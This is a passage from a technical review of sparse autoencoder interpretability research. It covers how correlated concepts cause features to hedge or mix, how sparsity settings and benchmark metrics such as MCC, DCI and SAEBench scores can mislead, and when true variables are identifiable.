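where $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the space of the new features' directions, and $P_{\text{random}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. A value above zero means that the old features changed along the new ones more than chance would explain. The measure uses only the decoder because absorption mainly alters the encoder of an existing feature.

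They made most of these measurements on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features, and checked the results on Llama-3.2-1B. Hedging was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 features or fewer. It dropped steeply as the SAEs became wider but never reached zero. It varied little between layers. SAEs that fix the number of active features hedged more than those with a sparsity penalty, as one would expect if the penalty discourages mixing positively correlated concepts.

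One experiment added a single feature to an SAE that already had 8,192. The new feature responded to stylesheets in the code of web pages. The old feature whose component along the new feature's direction shrank the most was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets. The theory predicts hedging between correlated features like these.

The hedging degree shows that hedging occurs, but not how much of a typical feature is wrong. Its value depends on how many features are added, and it rose until that number reached about 250. It also cannot detect a mixture with a concept that the 64 new features don't learn. On the other hand, it could rise because an old feature changed when a new one took over part of what it represented, even if the old feature had reasonably described a broad concept.

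### How many features may be active

An SAE with a feature for every concept can still hedge if too few features can be active at once. Suppose concept 1 occurs alone in 20% of inputs, concept 2 alone in another 20%, and both together in another 20%. An SAE has two features but can use only one per input. If the features match the true directions, the SAE misses one concept whenever both are present, for a loss of 0.200. If the feature for concept 2 tilts 32° toward $d_1$, the SAE reconstructs concept 2 less well when it occurs alone but captures most of the activation when both are present, and the loss falls to 0.076.

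Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this effect in larger synthetic models. They mostly used BatchTopK SAEs, which let the researcher directly set L0, the average number of active features per input. Their first model has five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. One concept correlates positively with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with five features and an L0 of 2 recovered all the true directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The features for the four other concepts each gained a positive component along the direction of the concept they all correlate with, but none along one another's directions. When the correlations were negative, that component was negative.

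The second model has 50 concepts with random correlations, and an average of 11 are present in each input. With an L0 of 11, the SAE again learned the true directions. With an L0 of 18, it learned many of them correctly and mixed others, and with an L0 of 5, every feature was wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true directions and also limited it to five features per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, so at this L0 the wrong features give a lower loss.

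This undermines a common way of comparing SAEs. Researchers plot how well each type reconstructs activations at various values of L0, and prefer the type with the better reconstruction at the same L0. In the 50-concept model, the trained SAE reconstructed activations better than the one with the true directions whenever L0 was below 11. At an L0 of 1 or 2, it explained more than twice as much of the variance, though its features hardly resembled the concepts. Researchers relying on these plots would reject a training method that always found the true directions.

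The argument applies only when L0 is too low, so its practical importance depends on the right L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate this value from the decoder. If a feature is pure and its concept is absent from an input, the feature's direction should have almost no overlap with the activation. A mixed feature overlaps with any input that contains one of its concepts. They rank the overlaps between features and inputs, then check one far enough down the list that its feature should be inactive. In the synthetic model, this overlap was smallest when L0 was 11.

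In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, simple classifiers that used only a few of the SAE's features also performed best at an L0 near 200. Most public SAEs for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could find an L0 have fewer than 100 active features. The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that many of those SAEs are too sparse, but weaker evidence that there is a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some features appeared to become purer while others became more mixed, and in one Gemma layer the overlap was slightly lower at an L0 well above 200 than near 200.

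The earlier measurements of hedging degree seem to conflict with this, because they showed L0 having only a minor effect compared with width. The conflict may come from the measure. Hedging degree measures what 64 extra features remove from the old ones, and extra features do not necessarily help an SAE that can use only a few per input.

Raising L0 late in training does not reliably correct the features an SAE learned while L0 was too low. In the 50-concept model, an SAE whose L0 started at 2 and gradually rose to 11 still had many wrong features, while one whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 learned the right ones.

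### Correlation or co-occurrence

In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) agree that mixing is the best solution for an SAE with limited capacity, but dispute that correlation causes it. They argue that mixing depends on how often concepts occur together, whether or not this is more often than chance would predict.

They analyse an SAE with two features and three concepts, where the least common concept, $i$, has no feature. The SAE can merge it with concept $j$ into a joint feature. When both features may be active, they prove that this lowers the error exactly when

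$$P(i \text{ and } j) > P(j \text{ without } i)$$

which means that $i$ is present in more than half of the inputs that contain $j$. Three independent concepts that are each present in 60% of inputs meet this condition, with no correlation at all. Conversely, suppose $j$ is present in 10% of inputs, and $i$ is present in 40% of those and nowhere else. Their correlation is 0.61, but merging them would increase the error.

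Both examples depend on simplifications that Mencattini and colleagues make so that the problem can be solved. In their model, a feature contains either all of a concept or none of it. Under that assumption, the SAE at the start of this section would keep a pure feature for concept 1, because concept 2 is present in only a quarter of the inputs that contain concept 1. Real features can contain a fraction of a concept, which is why the best angle was 17°. The SAEs in Mencattini and colleagues' model also have no biases. Without a bias, even the independent concepts in the table above would mix, and the best single direction would lie 32° from $d_1$. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a bias on those concepts and found no mixing. For ordinary SAEs, correlation is therefore a better guide than co-occurrence to which concepts mix. Co-occurrence still affects how much an SAE gains from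 mixing them. Two very rare concepts might correlate perfectly, but merging them would barely change the average error.

Mencattini and colleagues also prove that, in the same simplified model, the reconstruction error of any SAE with only pure features plus its average number of active features equals the average number of concepts present. If 11 concepts are present on average and the SAE uses five features on average, its error is 6. Only an SAE with mixed features can have a lower error without using more features.

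They conclude that mixing is a problem with the data, and that changing the SAE's design alone cannot remove it without more active features or a larger error. This is compatible with the synthetic experiments, in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso obtained pure features by allowing more of them to be active. It also suggests that a researcher who chooses her own training texts could prevent mixing by making all four combinations of two concepts equally common. Each concept is then present in exactly half of the inputs that contain the other, and merging them no longer reduces the error in this model.

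### Enough features and the right sparsity

Correlation alone did not cause mixing in any of these synthetic models. When Chanin and colleagues repeated their positive and negative correlation experiments with an SAE that had two features instead of one, it recovered both true directions, even at the low sparsity penalty that had allowed mixing before. The SAEs for five and 50 concepts also recovered the true directions at the right L0. In this respect, an SAE can do better than a difference of means. Hierarchical concepts are an exception, because adding a second feature replaces hedging with absorption.

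SAEs on language models may not meet these conditions. They probably have too few features. Even the widest ones appear to miss concepts, and Chanin and colleagues expect nearly every concept in a language model to correlate with some others. Hedging falls steeply as width increases, which suggests that each feature is damaged much less in large SAEs, but Chanin and colleagues tested no SAE wider than 65,536 features and no model larger than about 2 billion parameters. The right L0 is unknown, may differ from feature to feature, and is probably higher than most researchers have used.

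Meeting both conditions may not be enough at a larger scale. In *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 concepts, stronger correlations improved reconstruction but made the features slightly worse at detecting concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true directions even when the concepts were independent, so correlation is not the only reason SAEs fail.

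### When the true directions overlap

The synthetic models of hedging assume that every concept lies along a straight line perpendicular to all the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this makes their results stronger, because the SAEs fail under the conditions they were designed for. The assumption causes more difficulty when looking for hedging in a real network, where the directions of correlated concepts may already overlap, as those of service and food did in Klein's restaurant reviews.

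Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show how such overlaps can arise in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress these lists and rebuild them. Under strong compression, or with a penalty on large weights, the network gave related words similar directions. "December" then helped it rebuild "Christmas", because the two words often appear in the same passage. The directions for the months formed a circle, as they do in real language models. With weaker compression and no penalty, the clusters of related words became less distinct.

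An SAE that recovered the directions of "December" and "Christmas" perfectly would therefore have two similar decoder directions, and its "Christmas" feature would overlap with activations for passages that mention only December. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's overlap measure would count this as mixing. The measure can still compare two SAEs on the same network, since the network's own overlaps are the same for both, but even a perfect SAE might not score close to zero.

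*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, found that a network sometimes merges correlated concepts into a single direction. If a language model merges two concepts this way at some layer, its activations there no longer contain the separate amount of each, and an SAE cannot recover those amounts with any number of features.

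## What evaluations assume about independence

A mixed feature shows up in a test only if the concepts it mixes vary separately there, and many tests of featurizers do not ensure this. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers usually judge features one concept at a time, and under independence assumptions they leave unstated. "Independence" can mean any of these:

- The concepts are uncorrelated. Knowing that a sentence is about science says nothing about its sentiment.
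- The training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the two sets have the same mix of sentences.
- The concepts can change one at a time. Someone could make a cheerful science sentence gloomy and leave its subject alone.

A random held-out split comes from the same distribution as the training data, so if positive sentiment and science correlate at 0.8 in the training sentences, they correlate at about 0.8 in the held-out ones too. To test with uncorrelated concepts, researchers have to deliberately select or write test sentences that remove the correlation.

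Correlated concepts can usually still change separately. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit in which a thermostat makes temperature and current correlate, although each can vary without the other. Voltage, however, equals current times resistance, so it can't change while both of those stay fixed. Nested concepts limit text in a similar way, since a text about physics is also about science.

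The table compares a pure detector with the proxy $T + 0.6N$, where $T$ and $N$ again mark the target and the nuisance as present (1) or absent (0). Each concept is present in half of the texts, and the correlation between them in the training data is 0.8.

| Test | Pure detector | Proxy | Does it reveal the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target, held-out texts with the training correlation | 1 | 0.97 | Barely |
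| Correlation with the target, texts with uncorrelated concepts | 1 | 0.86 | Yes, but not which nuisance is involved |
| Correlation with the nuisance, texts with uncorrelated concepts | 0 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Change in score when only the nuisance changes | 0 | 0.6 | Yes, and by how much |
| Correlation with the target, texts labelled only for the target | 1 | Depends on an unmeasured correlation | No |

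Real detectors are noisy, so nobody would be suspicious of a 0.97. A researcher without labels for the nuisance could attribute even the 0.86 to noise. As with Klein's invented scores, AUROC does not reveal this proxy even on the uncorrelated texts. Decorrelating the test set therefore helps only if the score is sensitive to the mixture.

### The mean correlation coefficient

Researchers who try to recover hidden variables from data often use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) defines it as the average absolute correlation, from 0 to 1, between matched pairs of true and estimated variables.

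Mueller and colleagues adapt it to featurizers. Let $f_i$ be the value of feature $i$ and $z_j$ the label for concept $j$. For each concept, they find the feature that correlates most strongly with the labels in the training data,

$$i(j) = \arg\max_i \big|\rho_{\text{train}}(f_i, z_j)\big|$$

and then average the correlations of the chosen features on a test set in which the concepts are uncorrelated:

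$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_{\text{test}}(f_{i(j)}, z_j)$$

Using an uncorrelated test set is important because correlation between the true variables can inflate MCC. Joshi and colleagues built features that were fixed linear mixtures of the true variables, so that any misleading score would come from the metric and not from training. As the variables became more correlated, MCC rose toward 1 even though the mixtures stayed the same. They also proved that MCC reaches 1 in the limit of perfect correlation. A high MCC on correlated data is therefore weak evidence that each feature represents only one variable.

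Choosing and scoring features on the same dataset can also inflate scores, because among many random features, some will correlate with any concept by luck. Joshi and colleagues estimate that the best of $m$ useless features reaches a correlation of roughly $\sqrt{2 \log m / n}$ on $n$ examples, which is about 0.24 for 4,096 features and 300 examples. Scoring the chosen features on a different dataset avoids this inflation, since a feature that correlated by luck has no advantage on new data.

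Choosing the SAE feature that correlates best with a concept is still vulnerable to confounding in the training data. Suppose an SAE has a noisy sentiment feature that correlates with positive sentiment at 0.75, and a science feature that tracks science perfectly. If science and positive sentiment correlate at 0.8 in the training data, the science feature also correlates with positive sentiment at 0.8, so it is selected as the sentiment feature. It then scores 0 for sentiment on a test set where the two concepts are uncorrelated. That score accurately reflects the feature a researcher with only confounded data would end up using, but it doesn't show that the SAE lacks a sentiment feature.

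Mueller and colleagues also choose a feature for each concept separately, so the same feature can be matched to two concepts. A feature equal to $T + N$ could be the best available match for both $T$ and $N$, and would correlate with each at 0.71 on texts where the two are uncorrelated. Joshi and colleagues prevent this by using one-to-one matching, but they score only the matched pairs. A featurizer that has perfect features for one concept out of ten, and none for the other nine, therefore gets an MCC of 1.

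### How an average hides one bad pair

Confounding may damage only two concepts, while the score averages over many. Mueller and colleagues use four concepts in their experiment: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (subject area). Sentiment has three values and domain has four. They score each value separately, average within each concept, and then average over the concepts.

Suppose that correlating positive sentiment with science lowers the test correlation for each of these two values by 0.3, a serious fault. The average for sentiment falls by 0.1, which lowers the MCC by 0.025. The average for domain falls by 0.075, which lowers the MCC by 0.019. The MCC therefore drops by only 0.044, and in a benchmark with 100 binary concepts the same two drops would lower it by 0.006. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by also plotting the results for science and positive sentiment separately.

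### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

MCC gives one number and doesn't show what went wrong. A second family of scores is meant to separate the possible faults. Eastwood and Williams proposed disentanglement, completeness and informativeness in 2018, and *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added explicitness and size. Mueller and colleagues use all of these except size.

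Disentanglement and completeness start from a table of importances. Train a classifier to predict each concept from all the features, and let $R_{ij}$ be feature $i$'s share of the importance in predicting concept $j$, so that the shares for each concept add up to 1. Disentanglement compares the entries in a feature's row. After rescaling the row to add up to 1, which gives $P_{ij}$,

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

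where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. $D_i$ is 1 if the feature helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. Completeness does the same for a concept's column,

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij} \log R_{ij}$$

with the number of features as the base. It is 1 if a single feature does all the work of predicting the concept and falls as more features share it.

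Informativeness is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the whole set of features. Explicitness is high if a very simple classifier does as well as a complex one. Neither measure detects whether individual features mix concepts. For example, a linear classifier can recover both $T$ and $N$ perfectly from the features $T + N$ and $T - N$, even though each feature depends on both concepts.

We can compute the scores for a milder mixture using two noiseless features, $A = T + 0.6N$ and $B = N + 0.6T$.

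| Score | Pure features, $T$ and $N$ | Mixed features, $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| MCC, texts with a correlation of 0.8 | 1 | 0.97 |
| MCC, texts with uncorrelated concepts | 1 | 0.86 |
| Disentanglement and completeness, from a decision tree | 1 | 1 |
| Disentanglement and completeness, from linear weights | 1 | 0.05 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 1 |

The two rows for disentanglement differ because importance depends on the classifier. $A$ is 0 or 0.6 without the target and 1 or 1.6 with it, so a decision tree can find the target by checking whether $A$ exceeds 0.8. It never needs $B$, and $A$ gets all the importance. A linear model that tries to reproduce $T$ exactly has to subtract the nuisance:

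$$T = \frac{A - 0.6B}{0.64}$$

The weights on $A$ and $B$ have a ratio of 1 to 0.6, which gives importances of 0.625 and 0.375. This split is close to even, so the entropy formula gives a score of only 0.05.

Mueller and colleagues use impurity-based importances, the kind that decision trees provide. Their disentanglement scores could therefore miss a weak mixture, although noise would make the second feature somewhat useful to a tree. Scores can also penalize mixing too heavily. Joshi and colleagues found that disentanglement fell almost to zero for their linear mixtures, which made features that preserved all the information hard to tell from useless ones. They conclude that no single existing score is trustworthy in every setting, but their taxonomy leaves out discrete variables, which include most of the concepts in this literature.

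### Benchmarks that score one concept at a time

Labeling the same text for several concepts is expensive, so large benchmarks usually score each concept separately. AxBench does this, and so does the sparse probing test in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. For a concept such as "is in French", sparse probing picks the few SAE features whose average values differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a classifier on those features alone and measures its accuracy on held-out texts.

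If French texts in the collection are mostly about politics, a politics feature can help pass the test for French. The benchmark doesn't label politics in that task, so its score cannot show whether this has happened. Hard negatives, like those in AxBench, cover only the alternatives that the benchmark's designers thought of.

An SAE can also score well because it has so many features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with SAEs whose encoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the activation thresholds and decoder were trained. With one feature per concept, the SAE with the random encoder reached 0.65 accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

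### Synthetic concepts that occur independently

Synthetic activations solve the labelling problem because the researcher chooses which concepts are present in each input and each concept's direction. The researcher must also choose how the concepts co-occur, and the simplest choice is to make each one appear independently of the rest.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on synthetic inputs that each contain an average of 20 concepts from a set of 3,200, where every concept has a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The researchers made the setup as favorable to the SAEs as they could, including by giving them exactly 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data. When all the concepts were equally common, a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them,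 BatchTopK, had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the true direction for only 3 of the 3,200 concepts. In a more realistic setting with a few common concepts and many rare ones, the Top-k SAE recovered 43% of the directions. The other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them for common concepts.

Korznikov et al. acknowledge that real concepts correlate. They call it an open question how to add structured covariances without arbitrary assumptions, and argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder. Adding correlation alone probably would make the task harder, but their setting is also harder than a real network in one way, because its directions are more crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that this figure would be about 0.15 for a billion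 concepts in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Crowding could be a major cause of the failures, so a test with less crowding and more correlation would not necessarily give worse results.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published SynthSAEBench in February 2026 as a larger and more realistic synthetic test. Its standard version has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. The most common concepts are several hundred times as frequent as the rarest. About two thirds of the concepts belong to 128 family trees. Within a tree, a concept can appear only if its parent does, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal" can't appear together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, deliberately too few to give each concept its own.

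To make concepts correlate, the benchmark first draws a number $g_i$ for each concept from a standard normal distribution. The concept is present if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold that gives it the right frequency. For a frequency of 10%, for example, the threshold is 1.28. If the numbers for two concepts correlate, the concepts tend to occur together. (The family-tree rules apply afterwards.)

A full table of correlations would have 268 million entries, so the benchmark builds the numbers from a few shared ones:

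$$g_i = \sum_{k=1}^{25} F_{ik}\,\varepsilon_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\;\eta_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_{25}$ are random numbers that all the concepts share in a given input, $\eta_i$ is a random number for concept $i$ alone, and $\delta_i$ keeps the total variance at 1. The weights $F_{ik}$ are also random. Each $\varepsilon_k$ acts as a hidden common cause, and the $g_i$ are uncorrelated once all 25 are held fixed.

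These correlations are weak. In the standard version, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation between two of the $g_i$ is typically about 0.05, positive or negative. With a correlation of 0.05, two concepts that each appear in 10% of inputs would appear together in about 1.16% of them, compared with 1% if they were independent, so the correlation between the concepts themselves would be less than 0.02. A few of the 134 million pairs correlate far more strongly by chance, and the family trees add other strong correlations.

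Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the scale of the weights from 0 to 0.25 for several types of SAE, all with an L0 of 25. As correlations grew stronger, reconstruction improved in every type except Matryoshka SAEs, in which many features stopped firing. Detection got slightly worse, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's appearances that the feature catches. The results for MCC were mixed. MCC in this benchmark is the average cosine similarity between decoder directions and matched true directions, so its values are not comparable with those of Mueller and colleagues. Changing the number of shared causes from 1 to 100 made almost no difference.

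The benchmark's scale setting produces only weak correlations, so this result doesn't show that correlation hardly matters. The benchmark shrinks all the weights whenever the shared causes would account for more than 99% of any concept's variance. With this many concepts, that happens once the scale passes about 0.12, so typical correlations between the $g_i$ level off near 0.08 even at the highest setting. Klein's most confounded samples had a correlation of 0.8. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that the effect was masked by overlapping directions and the family trees, which they describe as an extreme form of correlation.

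The benchmark is more informative about how far SAEs fall short overall. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.97. Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, reconstructed best, but their features matched the concepts poorly. This is another reason to distrust plots of reconstruction against sparsity.

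### Which benchmark scores track the truth

Synthetic data can also test whether benchmarks are reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs and seven values of L0, and built synthetic versions of three SAEBench scores. Because the true directions are known, he could check whether better SAEs got better scores.

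Of the three evaluations, sparse probing tests one concept at a time, while the other two involve several. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deals directly with confounding. A researcher trains a probe for a target, such as profession, on data where the target always matches a nuisance, such as gender, then switches off the SAE features most associated with the nuisance and tests the probe on balanced data. The score is how much of the accuracy gap between the original probe and an unbiased one is closed by switching off those features. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the researcher switches off the features that matter most for one class, such as one profession, and checks that the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for related classes.

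The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the average cosine similarity of the SAE's directions with the true ones. For sparse probing, it covers tasks that involve at least one concept common enough for the SAE to have learned it.

| Score | Setting | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1, 4 or 16 features | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| SCR | 10 features switched off | 0.65 |
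| SCR | 100 | −0.15 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 100 | 0.46 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |

Even at its usual setting of 10 features, where SCR looks acceptable, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three variants of the synthetic data, its correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, with only five trained SAEs behind each figure. Chanin also followed SAEs on Gemma-2-2B through training. With 500 features switched off, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if the SAEs were getting worse. He recommends against using either score.

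The failure of SCR is not evidence against testing on balanced data. The correlation went from 0.65 to −0.64 when only the number of features switched off changed, while the biased probe and the balanced test stayed the same. Switching off 500 of an SAE's 4,096 features probably removes much more than the nuisance concept.

Sparse probing performed best, especially a version with 113 tasks instead of SAEBench's original five. When the classifier uses five features, that version's results vary so little between random seeds that a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs is meaningful. But scores approach a ceiling with 16 features, where nearly every trained SAE detected single concepts with more than 99% accuracy, even though its directions had an average similarity to the true ones of only 0.56 to 0.79.

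None of this shows that sparse probing would catch a proxy. Chanin validated it on data in which most concepts correlate only weakly. (His paper describes concepts outside the family trees as independent, unlike in the benchmark's standard version, but the difference is small at these strengths.) One of his control experiments suggests that the test can reward proxies. He included rare concepts for which an SAE of this size should have no feature. In the standard data, scores on these concepts had little relation to SAE quality, as they should. In two variants, one with more frequent concepts and one with more variable strengths, the rank correlation between the scores and SAE quality rose to about 0.7. Chanin's explanation is that the classifier could detect the rare concepts through features for correlated concepts.

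This check could not be used on two other SAEBench scores because they need real language. One measures whether a language model can predict from a written description when a feature will be active. The other measures whether editing features changes one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. Both gave fairly stable results when repeated, at least in their main versions, but stability is not evidence that they measure the right thing.

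### The case for simple tests

Testing SAEs on independent concepts is useful because it narrows down the possible causes of failure. If an SAE fails on data with many correlated, nested and overlapping concepts, the researcher cannot tell which of these properties was responsible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used independent concepts and an SAE with the right size and L0, so the failures cannot have come from correlation, too few features or the wrong sparsity. The Top-k SAE succeeded when the concepts were equally common, which shows that the task was solvable and that the rule for choosing active features made the difference.

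Simple tests are also easier to compare. Assuming independence avoids having to choose correlations, whereas 16,384 concepts can correlate in countless ways, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that they do not know which levels of correlation are realistic. If every research group chose its own correlations, a new method could look better because its developers had chosen convenient ones. Taking the correlations from real text, as Prieto and colleagues did with words from Wikipedia, would be less arbitrary, but words are only a rough substitute for the concepts inside a network. Single-concept benchmarks have a similar advantage, since probes, differences of means and SAEs can all be compared by their accuracy on the same labels.

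This defence supports conclusions drawn from failures better than those drawn from successes. A method that cannot separate independent concepts is unlikely to separate correlated ones, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument about data in which every concept is a straight line. But a method can succeed on independent concepts and still fail on correlated ones, as the one-feature SAE in the hedging experiments did.

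A researcher can keep most of the benefits of a simple test if she adds a single correlation and changes nothing else. If the features get worse as she strengthens the correlation, she knows the correlation is the cause. Mueller and colleagues do this by correlating science with positive sentiment, using real activations and an uncorrelated test set.

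## When the true variables can be recovered from correlated data

Better tests can reveal that a feature mixes two concepts, but not whether any method could have separated them using the same training data. That depends on whether the true variables are identifiable, meaning that the data and the method's assumptions determine them up to trivial changes such as order and scale. If the variables aren't identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help.

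### Two grades of identifiability

Let $z$ be the list of true variables behind an input and $\hat z$ the features that a method learns. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove results of two strengths. In the weaker kind, the features are a linear mixture of the variables plus a constant,

$$\hat z = A z + c$$

where $A$ can be any invertible matrix. In the stronger kind, each feature is a single variable, rescaled and shifted:

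$$\hat z = \Lambda \Pi z + c$$

Here $\Pi$ changes the order of the variables and $\Lambda$ multiplies each one by its own number.

The features $T+N$ and $T-N$ reach only the weaker grade. A linear classifier can recover both concepts from them, but training it requires labels. Steering with either feature alone changes both concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that a steering direction from a method with only the weaker guarantee may change every concept at once. According to Mueller and colleagues, perfect scores for informativeness and explicitness indicate the weaker grade, and the stronger grade also requires perfect scores for disentanglement and completeness.

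### Perfect and near-perfect correlation

Suppose the activations are $h = Tu + Nv$, without noise. If $T$ and $N$ are equal in every text, then $h = T(u+v)$, and the data determine only the sum of the two directions. For any vector $a$, the directions $u+a$ and $v-a$ fit just as well. Labels don't help, because the two concepts have identical labels. In this situation, Wang and Jordan's algorithm for finding features that cause a label (*Desiderata for Representation Learning*, 2021) learns neither concept.

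One positive text that is not about science lets us separate the two concepts, because its activation is $u$, and subtracting that from $u+v$ leaves $v$. Mueller and colleagues note that in theory two examples in which the concepts don't vary together are enough to separate them.

Two real texts also differ in length, wording and much else, and these differences remain after the subtraction. Averaging over many conflicting texts would remove them, but confounded data contain few such texts. Even with labels for both concepts, a least-squares estimate of $u$ needs $1/(1-r^2)$ times as many texts as it would if the concepts were uncorrelated. This factor is 2.8 when the concepts agree in 90% of texts and 25 when they agree in 99%. More texts would not correct a difference of means, because the weight it gives the nuisance concept depends only on the correlation. In the experiment by Mueller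 and colleagues, most methods, including probes, got worse once the training correlation exceeded 0.5.

### The impossibility theorem

Much of the theory comes from earlier work on images. Researchers trained variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few hidden variables and rebuild it from them, in the hope that each variable would capture one factor, such as colour or size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work in general without further assumptions.

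Their theorem starts from two or more independent variables $z$. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$. The easiest case is a pair of independent, normally distributed variables with equal variance. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

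which are again independent and normal. A process that starts from the rotated pair, undoes the rotation and then draws the image produces exactly the same images as the original process. A method that receives only the images therefore cannot determine which pair is the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this holds even with infinite data.

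Since these variables are independent, correlation does not cause the problem. The proof covers only independent variables, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out success in practice, because real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. But when the researchers trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels.

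Sparse autoencoders also assume that concepts add up linearly and that few are active at once. Older theorems on sparse coding guarantee recovery under similar assumptions, but Joshi and colleagues object that the theorems also require the true directions to overlap very little. Concepts that often occur together don't necessarily have overlapping directions, but they may if networks give related concepts similar directions, as the small networks of Prieto and colleagues did.

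### Correlated factors in images

Träuble and colleagues then trained 4,260 models to study what happens when the factors do correlate. They first proved that correlation biases a standard VAE against matching each hidden variable to a single true factor. The model treats its hidden variables as independent, so with such a match it would generate every combination of factors, including those that hardly ever occur in the training images. It can match the training distribution exactly only by mixing factors within its hidden variables.

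The experiments mostly supported this. On rendered images of coloured shapes, the researchers correlated an object's size with the viewing angle and scored how hard the two were to separate. The score was 0.08 without correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation grew stronger, while the median for the other pairs of factors stayed near 0.09. Typically, one hidden variable followed the common trend of the two factors and another followed deviations from it. On two other datasets the scores rose much less, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

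The mixed models still contained the information. One of them could rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and it placed them where its existing pattern would extend. This helps to explain why a repair that needed few labels worked. A linear map from the two mixed variables to the true factors, fitted on 100 labelled images, lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. The linear repair failed when the mixture involved more than two hidden variables, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

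These were small models trained from scratch on simple pictures, whereas interpretability researchers start with a network that is already trained. In later work, some researchers looked for a weaker assumption than independence, and others used pairs of examples instead of single ones.

### Possible combinations instead of equally common ones

Wang and Jordan proposed the weaker assumption, independent support, which means that every value of one variable can occur with every value of the other, however rarely. They prove that two variables with a hidden common cause still have independent support if the cause never rules out any value of either variable. In the press releases and court reports, sentiment and science have independent support because all four combinations occur, though two of them appear in only 9% of sentences each.

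Geometry shows why this helps for two on/off concepts in a linear network. Without noise, the activations are $0$, $u$, $v$ and $u+v$, the corners of a parallelogram. Its sides give the two concept directions, up to order and sign, even if two of the corners are very rare.

When one concept is nested inside another, as physics is inside science, only three combinations of the two can occur. If $u$ stands for science and $v$ for what physics adds, the activations are $0$, $u$ and $u+v$. These points form a triangle, and any two of its sides could be the concepts' directions. One choice is $u$ and $u+v$, which treats physics and the rest of science as two separate concepts. Absorption in a sparse autoencoder produces the same description.

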